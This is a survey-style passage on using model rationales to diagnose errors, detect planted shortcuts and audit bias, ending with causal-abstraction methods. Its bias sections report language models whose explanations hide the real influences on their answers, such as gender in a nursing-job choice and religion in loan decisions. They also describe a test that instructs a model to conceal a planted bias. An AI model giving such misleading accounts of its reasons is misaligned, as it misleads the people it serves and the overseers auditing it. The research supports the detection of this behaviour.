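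Sun and colleagues trained three models to prefer chains of thought that scored well on one faithfulness measure, and found that scores on other measures did not always improve. This is a reason to distrust progress on any single test. Four of the measures damage or reword the chain, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to test how much the answer depends on it. Training on one of these improved scores on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. A different measure alters the model's weights to remove the knowledge behind a step, to test whether the answer changes. Training on that measure carried over more reliably, improving scores on the other kinds of measure in 47 of 55 comparisons.

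## Using rationales to diagnose systematic errors

A *systematic error* is a group of failures with a common cause. For example, if a model gets 100 reviews wrong and 60 of those failures come from one misread word, someone can fix that problem. When failures have unrelated causes, there is little to do except train a better model.

In a small programming example from *Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (2026), a language model attempted the same task five times and failed every time. Each version of its code read a number straight into a type that cannot hold anything above 65,535, so an input of 70000 produced a "not a number" error, and the required "out of range" error could never occur. One written rule fixed this, as a second round of tests confirmed. Five runs of one task are little evidence that the rule would help elsewhere, but anyone who read the code could see the cause of the failures.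 A classifier outputs only a label, which doesn't show what caused an error, so a rationale is a natural place to start looking.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A model predicts whether a beer review has a positive smell score and selects a few words as its rationale. On 1,000 test reviews, it makes 100 errors. An analyst reads the rationales for all 100 and notices that 60 include the word "funk".

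Reading all the errors matters because sorting a small sample by hand can give biased and incomplete conclusions, as Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) warn in *Errudite*. Grouping errors by rationale suggests why the model fails, while grouping them by topic only shows where. The prompts in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) likewise ask a language model to group wrong answers by the evidence that failed and by what made the wrong answer tempting. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a language model to merge error types with similar meanings. This saves reading time, but errors with similar descriptions can have different causes.

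The 60 errors mean little until the analyst looks at the correct predictions, since "funk" might be in most rationales.

| Rationale | Errors | Correct predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes "funk" | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Does not include "funk" | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

The model is nearly five times as likely to be wrong when the rationale includes "funk". Comparing these errors with the correct predictions can also narrow the hypothesis. Suppose 52 of the 60 errors are reviews of sour beers such as gueuze, but only 30 of the 180 correct predictions are. With "funk" in the rationale, the error rate is then 63% for sour beers (52 of 82) and 5.1% for other beers (8 of 158). The rate for other beers is about the same as when the rationale doesn't include the word. This suggests that the model treats "funk" as a complaint, which is reasonable for a spoiled lager but wrong for a gueuze.

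That is still only a correlation, because reviews of sour beers contain other unusual words too. The analyst therefore deletes "funk" from the 60 misclassified reviews and reruns the model, which now classifies 45 of them correctly.

The analyst should run two further tests to make this result easier to interpret. The first is to delete some other word from the same 60 reviews, because when a model has only two possible outputs, any deletion that changes a wrong output corrects it. If deleting the other word corrects only five outputs, "funk" matters more than an arbitrary word. The second test is to delete "funk" from the 180 reviews that the model got right. If the model then gets 36 of them wrong, the word was useful evidence in those reviews, and deleting it everywhere would reduce the errors among these 240 reviews only from 60 to 51 (15 old and 36 new).

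A better repair is to add correctly labelled reviews of funky sour beers to the training data and retrain. The retest needs new reviews because the analyst chose "funk" for how much it stood out in the old ones, where the problem will therefore tend to look somewhat worse than it is. The retest also needs reviews of spoiled lagers, to check whether the model has learned to ignore the word altogether.

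Even a complete success would leave 55 of the original errors unexplained. In 15 of these, the rationale included "funk", but deleting the word did not correct the error. Something else may have caused the error, or another word may have been enough to produce it even without "funk", just as either of the two sentences about aroma is enough on its own.

The procedure starts from text in the rationale, so it is less suited to finding evidence that the model misses. For example, an automatic reviewer could cite only sensible passages and still overlook a flaw in the argument. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) exposed this kind of failure using altered versions of nearly 150 full papers. Adding a flaw to a paper reveals the failure if the review does not mention it.

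### Searching for word patterns

An analyst can also look for shortcuts before they cause errors. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) searches the training data for word sequences that occur often and strongly correlate with one of the model's outputs. It then inserts each sequence into other texts for which the model has no clear prediction. If the average probability of the associated output is above 0.7, it keeps the sequence as a rule. One rule for a model trained on film reviews is that "because he's" leads to a negative prediction.

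This test checks whether a sequence is sufficient to tip an undecided text. The same sequence may have little effect on a real review that contains plenty of other evidence, so the analyst would still need to edit real examples that the model got wrong. Some of the generated texts are also ungrammatical, such as "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking", and the model's reaction to them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary reviews. The test removed 50 of 67 candidate sequences for SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, but only 3 of 130 for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset.

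To measure how many shortcuts DISCO finds, Zhang and colleagues planted nonsense phrases such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" in the training data. A phrase appeared in either 20% or 80% of the examples, and either 60% or 90% of those had the same label. DISCO found every planted phrase on MultiRC but did not find all of them on SST-2, even when the phrases were common and strongly linked to the label.

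The misses are hard to interpret because the evidence that the models had learned the phrases came from DISCO itself, so a missed phrase might be one that the model never used. The accuracy results don't show whether the models used the phrases either. The abstract mentions an 18.8% fall in performance, but the results section describes a minimal effect on test performance, and the test data contained none of the phrases.

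Four machine-learning developers also judged whether rules from models trained on ordinary data were bad reasons for a prediction. They agreed completely about the MultiRC rules, but their agreement score for one SST-2 model was −0.041 (0 is the level expected by chance), mostly because its rules were very short, such as "n't" for negative. So even when a rule describes the model correctly, people may disagree about whether it is a fault.

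### Why a code model predicts badly

*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) proposes *do-code*, a method for models that predict program code. Unlike DISCO, which is used to find causes of the output, *do-code* is used to find causes of accuracy. Accuracy depends on both the output and the label, so a factor can lower it by misleading the model or by making the correct answer harder to predict.

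The user draws a causal graph, decides which variables to adjust for, estimates the effect and then tries to refute the estimate. For example, the user can replace the supposed cause with a random variable, which should reduce the estimated effect to zero.

Palacio and colleagues asked whether bugs make code harder to predict. For a GPT-2 model, the distance between the distributions of prediction loss for buggy and fixed code was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. After adjusting for properties such as code length, the estimated effect of bugs on the loss was only −0.0002. Palacio and colleagues conclude that confounding explains the difference.

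There may be a simpler explanation than a confounder. The study used bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times, and averages over large resamples vary very little. Two distributions of such averages can be far apart even when the difference between their means is tiny. If the distance was measured between such distributions, it could be large even though the effect is negligible. The result is still useful because it suggests that bugs make little difference on average. But an average near zero can hide groups of programs in which bugs help or hurt, and an error analysis is meant to find those groups.

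Another estimate by Palacio and colleagues depends heavily on the method. They compared pieces of code that differed only in details such as variable names and layout. When they adjusted for code properties, the estimated effect of these differences on the loss was 0.56 to 0.87 across three models. Using the number of word fragments as an instrumental variable instead gave an effect below 0.002. They describe the larger estimates as stable, but adding an artificial hidden confounder cut them by slightly more than half.

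A successor paper, *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It compares three prompts for code completion with GPT-3 and reports that more detailed prompts had no significant effect. Only the estimator that matches similar cases supports this, with p-values of 0.42 and 0.29. The other estimates all have p-values of 0.001, though half of these effects are very small.

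The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and seem to have used the same pieces of code with each, so they could simply have compared results across prompts for each piece. Adjusting for confounders makes sense when nobody can rerun the process, but it adds unnecessary assumptions when we can run the model again on an edited input.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a shortcut in the data, because they then know which tokens the explanation should identify. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts and let the tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counts only if another one is present, and a pair of tokens whose order matters. The two-token versions resemble a real shortcut in film reviews, where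 models learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" alone is not a sign of a bad film.

They also checked that the models used the tokens, which makes the results easier to interpret than DISCO's. On test data where only the tokens determined the label, models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

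The table gives results for IMDB film reviews. The score is the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. It counts the top word for single-token shortcuts and the top two words for the others. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Ranking method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
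| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

All three methods find single tokens in the LSTM, but their success there does not predict how well they find pairs of tokens. Small choices in how a method is applied also affect its score. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its size lowered the score to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all datasets and shortcuts.

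A score of 0.5 for a pair typically means that only one of its tokens is ranked near the top. An analyst might delete that token and fix the error without learning that the token matters only in combination with the other. In the invented beer example, the rationale might include "funk" but not the words that identify the beer as a gueuze. On a dataset of toxic comments, an analyst who ranked the LSTM's input words by gradient size would have had to read to the 26th word, on average, to see both tokens of a context-dependent shortcut.

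Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may not recur. Before relying on an explanation method, it is sensible to plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in a copy of the training data, train the same type of model on it, and test the method on that model.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A planted shortcut is easier to find than an unknown one because the researcher knows which inputs contain it and can ask for explanations of those. A program can score the ranking, so nobody has to spot the shortcut. Invented tokens are also easier to notice than a word like "funk", which fits naturally in a beer review.

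Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes made it choose the signal's class more than 85% of the time.

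For hand X-rays with the tag, heat maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag (1 means identical). Maps from models that did not rely on it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore some reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming one requires removing the tag and running the model again. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Length and writing style may pose a similar problem in text because no particular word expresses them.

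Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a model before. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
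|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only people who clearly rejected the defective model were those who had been warned and who saw the importance of named concepts, a method that requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance. The study's conclusion is fair, but the explanations helped somewhat even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw either heat maps or named concepts gave the defective model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated both models the same.

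*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts after all. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as detection. Explanations from a defective model and a sound one can differ measurably, but an analyst usually has only one model and so cannot make the comparison. In Adebayo and colleagues' results for hand X-rays without the hospital tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of model, but this difference gave an analyst no reason to look for a tag.

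In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) review work that uses explanations to expose possible faults in models and people's feedback to fix them. They note that researchers mean different things by "debugging", which makes results hard to compare. Recognising a bad rule, rejecting a defective model and repairing it are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

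Comparing errors with correct cases is useful for finding unknown shortcuts because the analyst does not have to guess the feature first. Automatic edits can also help. Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences in controlled ways, has revealed model behaviour that human experts easily miss. Both approaches identify possible shortcuts, which the analyst then has to test.

### Repairing a model can hide the original fault

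Many of the methods in earlier sections train a model to avoid spurious text, so the new rationales describe the repaired model rather than the original. For example, Chang and colleagues' invariant method, as intended, never selected the planted punctuation that the ordinary model often selected. Someone who used the repaired model's rationales to diagnose the ordinary model would wrongly conclude that punctuation played no part in its predictions.

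This matters most when the original model has already been used. If a website has ranked beers with it for a year, the owner needs to know which rankings the word "funk" affected. A new model that handles the word properly cannot show this, so the owner has to keep the original model and run it on edited versions of the old reviews. Palacio and colleagues similarly present do-code as a way to analyse predictions, not to improve them.

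The repaired model can still help with the diagnosis, because text that the original model selects and the repaired model does not is a candidate shortcut. However, two models trained in the same way from different random starting points may select different text. Training the original design again from a new starting point would show how much difference to expect by chance.

Comparing rationales cannot establish that the repair worked, either. Like "Iran" in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, "funk" could still influence the output without appearing in the rationale. A better test is to run both models on the same pairs of original and edited reviews. If deleting "funk" changes the original model's output in 45 of the 60 reviews and the repaired model's output in only 4 (again invented numbers), that is evidence that the original model relied on the word and that the repair reduced this reliance.

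Diagnosing a model's errors before repairing it is usually better, because some repairs depend on the diagnosis. For example, invariance training often needs environments chosen with a particular shortcut in mind. A repair that removes several shortcuts at once may also improve accuracy without revealing which of them caused the errors. Other models may have the same fault if their training data contains one of these shortcuts.

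## Using rationales to detect bias

Error analysis starts from outputs that disagree with the labels, so it misses biased outputs that agree with them. If recruiters rejected women they would have interviewed had the women been men, a model that copies their decisions perfectly makes no errors. An auditor therefore has to look for bias directly. Checking only the rationales that cite gender would miss cases, because many models leave gender out of their rationales even when it affects the output.

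### What counts as bias

*Bias* here means an unjustified effect of a protected attribute, such as gender or race, on the model's output. People also use the word for unequal error rates and for prejudiced labels, and a model can have any one of these problems without the others.

A model that ignores gender can still wrongly reject 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, for instance if more of the women have foreign degrees that it misreads. A model can also start using gender without its overall error rate changing. Suppose a model assesses 100 women, rejecting 10 who are qualified and accepting 10 who are not. If someone adds a small penalty for being a woman, the model might reject 15 qualified women and accept 5 unqualified ones, which leaves the error rate at 20%.

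Prejudice in the labels is harder to detect because auditors usually check the model against those labels. The model that copies biased recruiters has an error rate of zero on those labels for both men and women.

### Direct and indirect effects

In a hypothetical example, a model reads the CVs of a group of men and recommends 60% of them for interview. An auditor wants to know how it would have treated the same people if they had been women. The auditor could change only the pronouns, or change everything that would have followed from being a woman, which in this example means more career gaps spent caring for children.

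| Pronouns | Career history | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| Man's | Unchanged | 0.60 |
| Woman's | Unchanged | 0.58 |
| Man's | As it would have been for a woman | 0.51 |
| Woman's | As it would have been for a woman | 0.48 |

The *total effect* of gender is 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12. The *direct effect*, from changing only the man's pronouns, is 0.58 − 0.60 = −0.02. The *indirect effect*, from changing only his career history, is 0.51 − 0.60 = −0.09.

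The direct and indirect effects add up to −0.11, which is 0.01 short of the total effect, because the model penalises the same gaps slightly more when the applicant is a woman. The altered history lowers the model's output by 0.09 with a man's pronouns and by 0.10 with a woman's.

Suppose the model rejects one of the fully altered CVs, and its rationale is that the CV has two career gaps. When the auditor fills the gaps in the CV, the model recommends an interview. The rationale is faithful, because the gaps did cause the rejection, but it does not show how gender led to the rejection. Even a perfect account of the model's computation would not show this, because the link between gender and career gaps arises in applicants' lives. The auditor needs evidence of that link, much as LIBERTy needs equations to determine what else changes with a nurse's gender.

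Which of these effects counts as bias is a moral and legal question. Someone who thinks gaps are a fair reason to doubt an applicant's skills will object only to the 0.02, while someone who thinks nobody should lose an interview because they cared for children will object to the whole 0.12. Many legal systems distinguish between treating a woman worse because she is a woman and applying a neutral rule that disadvantages women, but they differ on when an employer may justify such a rule.

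*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) describes criteria that correspond to these positions. *Counterfactual fairness* compares the output with what it would have been after an intervention on the protected attribute, including the effects of that intervention on other variables. A *path-specific effect* counts only the influence transmitted along chosen causal paths, so an auditor can exclude paths considered acceptable.

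Moradi also looks for sets of input features that tend to influence predictions together, and compares their influence across groups of people. If career gaps and part-time work carried much more weight in predictions about women, they might be *proxies*, features that stand in for gender. Moradi treats such patterns as hypotheses to test by intervention. That caution is justified, since the features may carry more weight only because they vary more among women.

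### Locating gender effects inside a model

A variable, such as career history, that carries an indirect effect is called a *mediator*. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea early on to language models, treating parts of the network itself as mediators.

They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In their worked example these were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio:

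13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93.

They run the model on both prompts to find out how much of this effect passes through one *neuron*, a single number in the network's representation of a word. To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they replace "nurse" with "man" in the prompt but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

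The total effect of 93 overstates the stereotype. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12, because "the man said that" correctly makes "he" more likely. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry ordinary information about gender rather than a stereotype.

Another of their tests largely avoids this problem. It uses prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). For a model without stereotypes about nurses and farmers, changing "she" to "he" should not affect which continuation is more likely. On one set of such sentences, the total effect of this change was 0.25 for the small version of GPT-2 and 1.05 for the largest, compared with 0.07 for a small network with random weights.

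The mediators in this test were *attention heads*, which control how much the processing of one word draws on others. In small GPT-2, altering 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as altering all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in two neighbouring layers. This gives developers a short list of heads to try repairing. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) applies the same definitions to GLIP, a model that combines images and text.

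The method requires access to the model's internals, which auditors of commercial models usually lack. It also doesn't produce an explanation that a rejected applicant could understand.

### Explanations that omit the attribute

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' written explanations reveal social bias. It took ambiguous questions, each about two people, from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing or saying. A model that chose by stereotype could then cite this evidence instead. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), the models' explanations did sometimes mask social bias in this way.

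In a similar example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate, and Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now Candidate A, 70% of the time.

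None of the explanations mentioned gender. They cited traits and skills in over 80% of cases and age in 62% to 72%. One explanation was that the 26-year-old woman's youth might give her more energy for the job. Another, written after the swap, was that the 54-year-old woman's age meant more life and work experience. Each looks reasonable alone, so a reader would need to see both to suspect that age was not the deciding factor.

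Matton and colleagues designed the question to produce this result, and they discarded responses in which the model declined to choose. The result shows that such omissions occur, but not how often they occur in real hiring.

### Causal concept faithfulness

To find omissions without guessing the attribute in advance, Matton and colleagues compare the concepts that influence a model's answers with the concepts its explanations cite. They call the agreement between the two *causal concept faithfulness*, and measure it as follows:

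1. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, their current values and plausible alternatives. It also assigns each concept to a broader category, such as identity or behaviour.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to change one concept while keeping the rest fixed. It either replaces the value, for instance by swapping the two people's genders, or removes the information.
3. The model under test answers the original and each edited question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
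4. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original question and records which concepts they present as having influenced the answer.

If *x* is the question and *x*<sub>*c*→*c*′</sub> the version with a concept changed from *c* to *c*′, the concept's causal effect is the average over the alternative values of

KL(*P*(*Y*|*x*<sub>*c*→*c*′</sub>) ‖ *P*(*Y*|*x*)),

where *Y* is the model's answer. For the gender swap in the nursing example, this gives 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The concept's *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that cite it, which for gender is 0. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in a question. Since a question may have only three or four concepts, a statistical model pools information across questions, on the assumption that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size.

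The measure covers only direct effects, because Matton and colleagues expect an explanation to mention what influenced the answer directly. In the invented hiring example, an explanation that cited career gaps and omitted gender would score well, because the pronouns have little direct effect. An auditor concerned about the total effect of 0.12 would need a different test.

The table gives the average scores on 30 BBQ questions and 30 medical exam questions about patients, with 90% intervals in brackets.

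| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. As a check, Matton and colleagues looked at the five social questions that had fairly clear answers, where they expected the models to rely on the evidence. All three models scored 0.95.

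On the ambiguous questions, explanations from the GPT models nearly always cited behaviour and omitted identity, regardless of how much each was measured to affect the answers. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, citing ambiguity. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. Those references had therefore contributed to its refusal, but it never gave them as a reason. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers.

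In another question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model must say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time, but 95% of the time when the text no longer mentioned race or gender. When the Black man was the one asking about prices, the rate was at least double the original 8%. Mentioning race and gender thus made the model much more reluctant to accuse anyone, and, to a lesser extent, the model was biased against the Black man. Its explanations mentioned neither influence, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

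A higher score doesn't necessarily mean less harm. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social questions, but its explanations masked social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often left out the effect of safety training. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered GPT-3.5's score to 0.61 and hardly changed the other two models' scores.

The medical questions revealed omissions unrelated to social bias. One question described a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects on its answers were at most 0.10. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32). GPT-4o's explanations also scored poorly on this question, but none of its reported effects exceeded 0.04. Because the score is a correlation, it depends on the relative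 sizes of the effects, so it can be low when explanations omit something that barely affected the answers.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) address omissions by changing the answer rather than the explanation. An auxiliary model finds the concepts that the explanation does not cite and deletes them from the question. The original model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation. In the nursing example, the second query would not mention gender, so gender could not directly influence the new answer.

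The test used 100 BBQ questions, with 30 sampled responses per version. A concept counted as hidden if its causal effect, relative to the other concepts in the question, was well above its rate of mention.

| Model | Hidden concepts before | Hidden concepts after | Chance that two explanations disagree about a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 19 | 10 | 6.2% |
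| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 16 | 11.4% |

The last column suggests why the method failed for Qwen3.5-9B. If a model cites a concept in 90% of its explanations, two of them disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. When explanations vary like this, each run deletes different concepts, so the model answers a different question each time, which creates new hidden influences. Luo and colleagues reduced the count for this model to 6 by also splitting the question into parts that the model answered separately.

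Even with a consistent model, the attribute may have some influence. Gender is present when the model writes its first explanation, and that explanation determines what the second query contains. In Matton and colleagues' example, GPT-3.5 cited age in 62% of explanations before the gender swap and 72% after it. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, gender affects how often age remains after the deletion. This is similar to how the selector used "Iran" to decide which words to pass on.

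Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats concepts as independent. In the invented hiring example, deleting the pronouns would leave the career gaps and most of the total effect in place. The method also does not address explanations that cite irrelevant concepts.

### Searching for unstated biases automatically

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate the search for attributes that affect decisions but rarely appear in the stated reasons. A language model reads 30 cases and proposes attributes that might matter. Their program then writes two versions of each case, one with the attribute strengthened and one with it weakened or removed, and compares the decisions.

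The test uses only the pairs in which the decision changes. If an attribute has no effect, random changes should go in each direction about equally often. Suppose that giving 1,000 CVs a woman's pronouns turns 30 acceptances into rejections and 10 rejections into acceptances. The net effect is 2 percentage points, and an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. With 100 CVs and changes of 3 and 1, the net effect is the same, but an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 60% of the time, so an audit this small provides almost no evidence about whether the pronouns affect decisions.

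To limit false alarms, the program also makes its threshold stricter as it tests more attributes. With 50 attributes, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the program would miss the effect in the 1,000 CVs. The program reports an attribute only if the model cites that attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Every gender effect they report favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the group associated with a minority. In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. They also found effects that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

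Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

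To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes without revealing that it was doing so. The program found 85% of these planted biases and correctly excluded every case in which the researchers had told the model to state its bias.

The program could still miss several kinds of bias. It cannot test an attribute that the language model does not propose. If gender helps some applicants and harms equally many others, the changes cancel out and the test finds nothing. The 30% limit also excludes an influence that a model mentions in 40% of the changed decisions, even though it goes unstated in the other 60%. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no unstated biases in admissions, mainly because it mentioned demographic factors so often, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases still exist.

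"Bias" here means any systematic effect of an attribute, justified or not. A preference for good English might be reasonable for some jobs but indefensible for a loan, so someone must still judge whether each effect is acceptable. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes, but some rewrites for the remaining attributes may still have changed more than intended.

### Is most unfaithfulness concealed bias?

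These studies look only for social bias, so they cannot show what share of all unfaithfulness it accounts for. Mayne and colleagues' simulatability study provides some evidence. For each feature, they divided the rate at which explanations misled all five simulators when the feature changed by the rate when it stayed the same.

When models predicted people's incomes, this ratio was between 1.25 and 1.3 for occupation and higher for education, for which the paper gives both 1.4 and 1.6. It was about 1 for sex, race and age, so changing them did not make misleading explanations more common. In predictions of breast cancer recurrence, radiation therapy had the highest ratio, 1.83. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the unfaithfulness they measured mostly reflects difficulty explaining how relevant features were used, rather than an attempt to hide social bias.

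The result is evidence against a large concealed effect of sex on the income task. Suppose 7% of explanations mislead when sex stays the same, and changing sex alters another 3% of outputs for reasons no explanation mentions. If all those cases misled the simulators, the rate would rise to 10% and the ratio to 1.4.

But a simulator can guess the effect of sex without the explanation. The income data come from the 1994 US census, and a language model may well predict higher earnings for a man than for a similar woman. It would then predict the change correctly even if the explanation omitted sex, and the omission would not count as misleading. Sex is also legitimate evidence about what someone earned in 1994, so there is less reason to leave it out of an explanation than when a model chooses whom to interview.

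It is reasonable to believe that most misleading explanations have nothing to do with protected attributes, but that some omit a protected attribute that affected the prediction. A protected attribute with an effect of 3 percentage points may account for few of a model's misleading explanations and still change the outcome for 3,000 people in 100,000.

### What a clean rationale cannot prove

A company could not defend its model against a charge of gender bias just by producing 1,000 rejections whose rationales never mention gender. GPT-3.5 could have supplied such rationales for the nursing job. The company would also have to run the same applications with the pronouns changed, and if this produced a net change in 2% of the decisions, the rationales would not be a defence.

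If no decisions changed, that would be good evidence against a direct effect of the pronouns on those applications. It would not rule out an effect of names or women's colleges, which the company would have to test separately, or an indirect effect of gender through career gaps. Estimating the indirect effect requires a model of how gender affects careers, and people may reasonably disagree about which model is right.

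A rationale for one decision also doesn't show how the model treats other people. If a woman is rejected and the rationale lists two career gaps, she can't tell whether the model would have selected a man with the same gaps for an interview. In the invented example, the gaps count slightly more against women than against men, which only a comparison of matched CVs would reveal.

A mention of a protected attribute does not prove bias either. Grok 4.1 Fast's output sometimes mentioned a loan applicant's heritage but described it as irrelevant to the decision. Running the application again with a different heritage would test whether that is true.

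## Whether a rationale can say what the model computes

If changing an applicant's heritage reverses a loan decision, heritage affected the output, regardless of the rationale. But a rationale that passes such a test may not describe how the model reached its decision. Inferring that it does requires an extra premise, which is false even for very simple networks.

### From behaviour to computation

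The argument goes like this:

1. The rationale names a factor as the reason for the output.
2. When someone changes that factor, the output changes as the rationale implies.
3. Therefore, the rationale describes the computation that produced the output.

The conclusion can be false even if the first two statements are true, because different computations can respond to the factor in the same way. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that exactly one computation fits the behaviour.

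Two networks can add three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, in different orders. Network A computes (*x* + *y*) + *z*, and network B computes *x* + (*y* + *z*). They give the same output for every input, so changing the input cannot distinguish them. The rationale "the network added the first two digits and then the third" therefore predicts every output of both networks, but it describes only network A's computation.

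Most of the tests in earlier sections have the same limit because they change only the text a model reads or writes. The select-then-predict design is meant to avoid this limit by fixing part of the computation in advance, but the selector can still pass a code to the predictor.

### Moving a sum from one run to another

We have to intervene inside the two networks to tell them apart. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses an *interchange intervention*, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Suppose we think a location in network A holds the sum of the first pair. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), copy the state at that location from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If we are right, the location now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

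If we repeat the experiment on network B, copying the value from the location that holds the sum of the last pair, we also get 12. That location now holds 11 instead of 5, and 1 + 11 = 12. The results agree because the first and last digits are both 3 higher in the second input. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, network A gives 12 and network B gives 15. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence. Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million ordered pairs.

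Let *C* be the simple model that adds the first pair first, *S* its variable for that sum, *N* the network and *L* the location. The requirement is that for all inputs *a* and *a*′,

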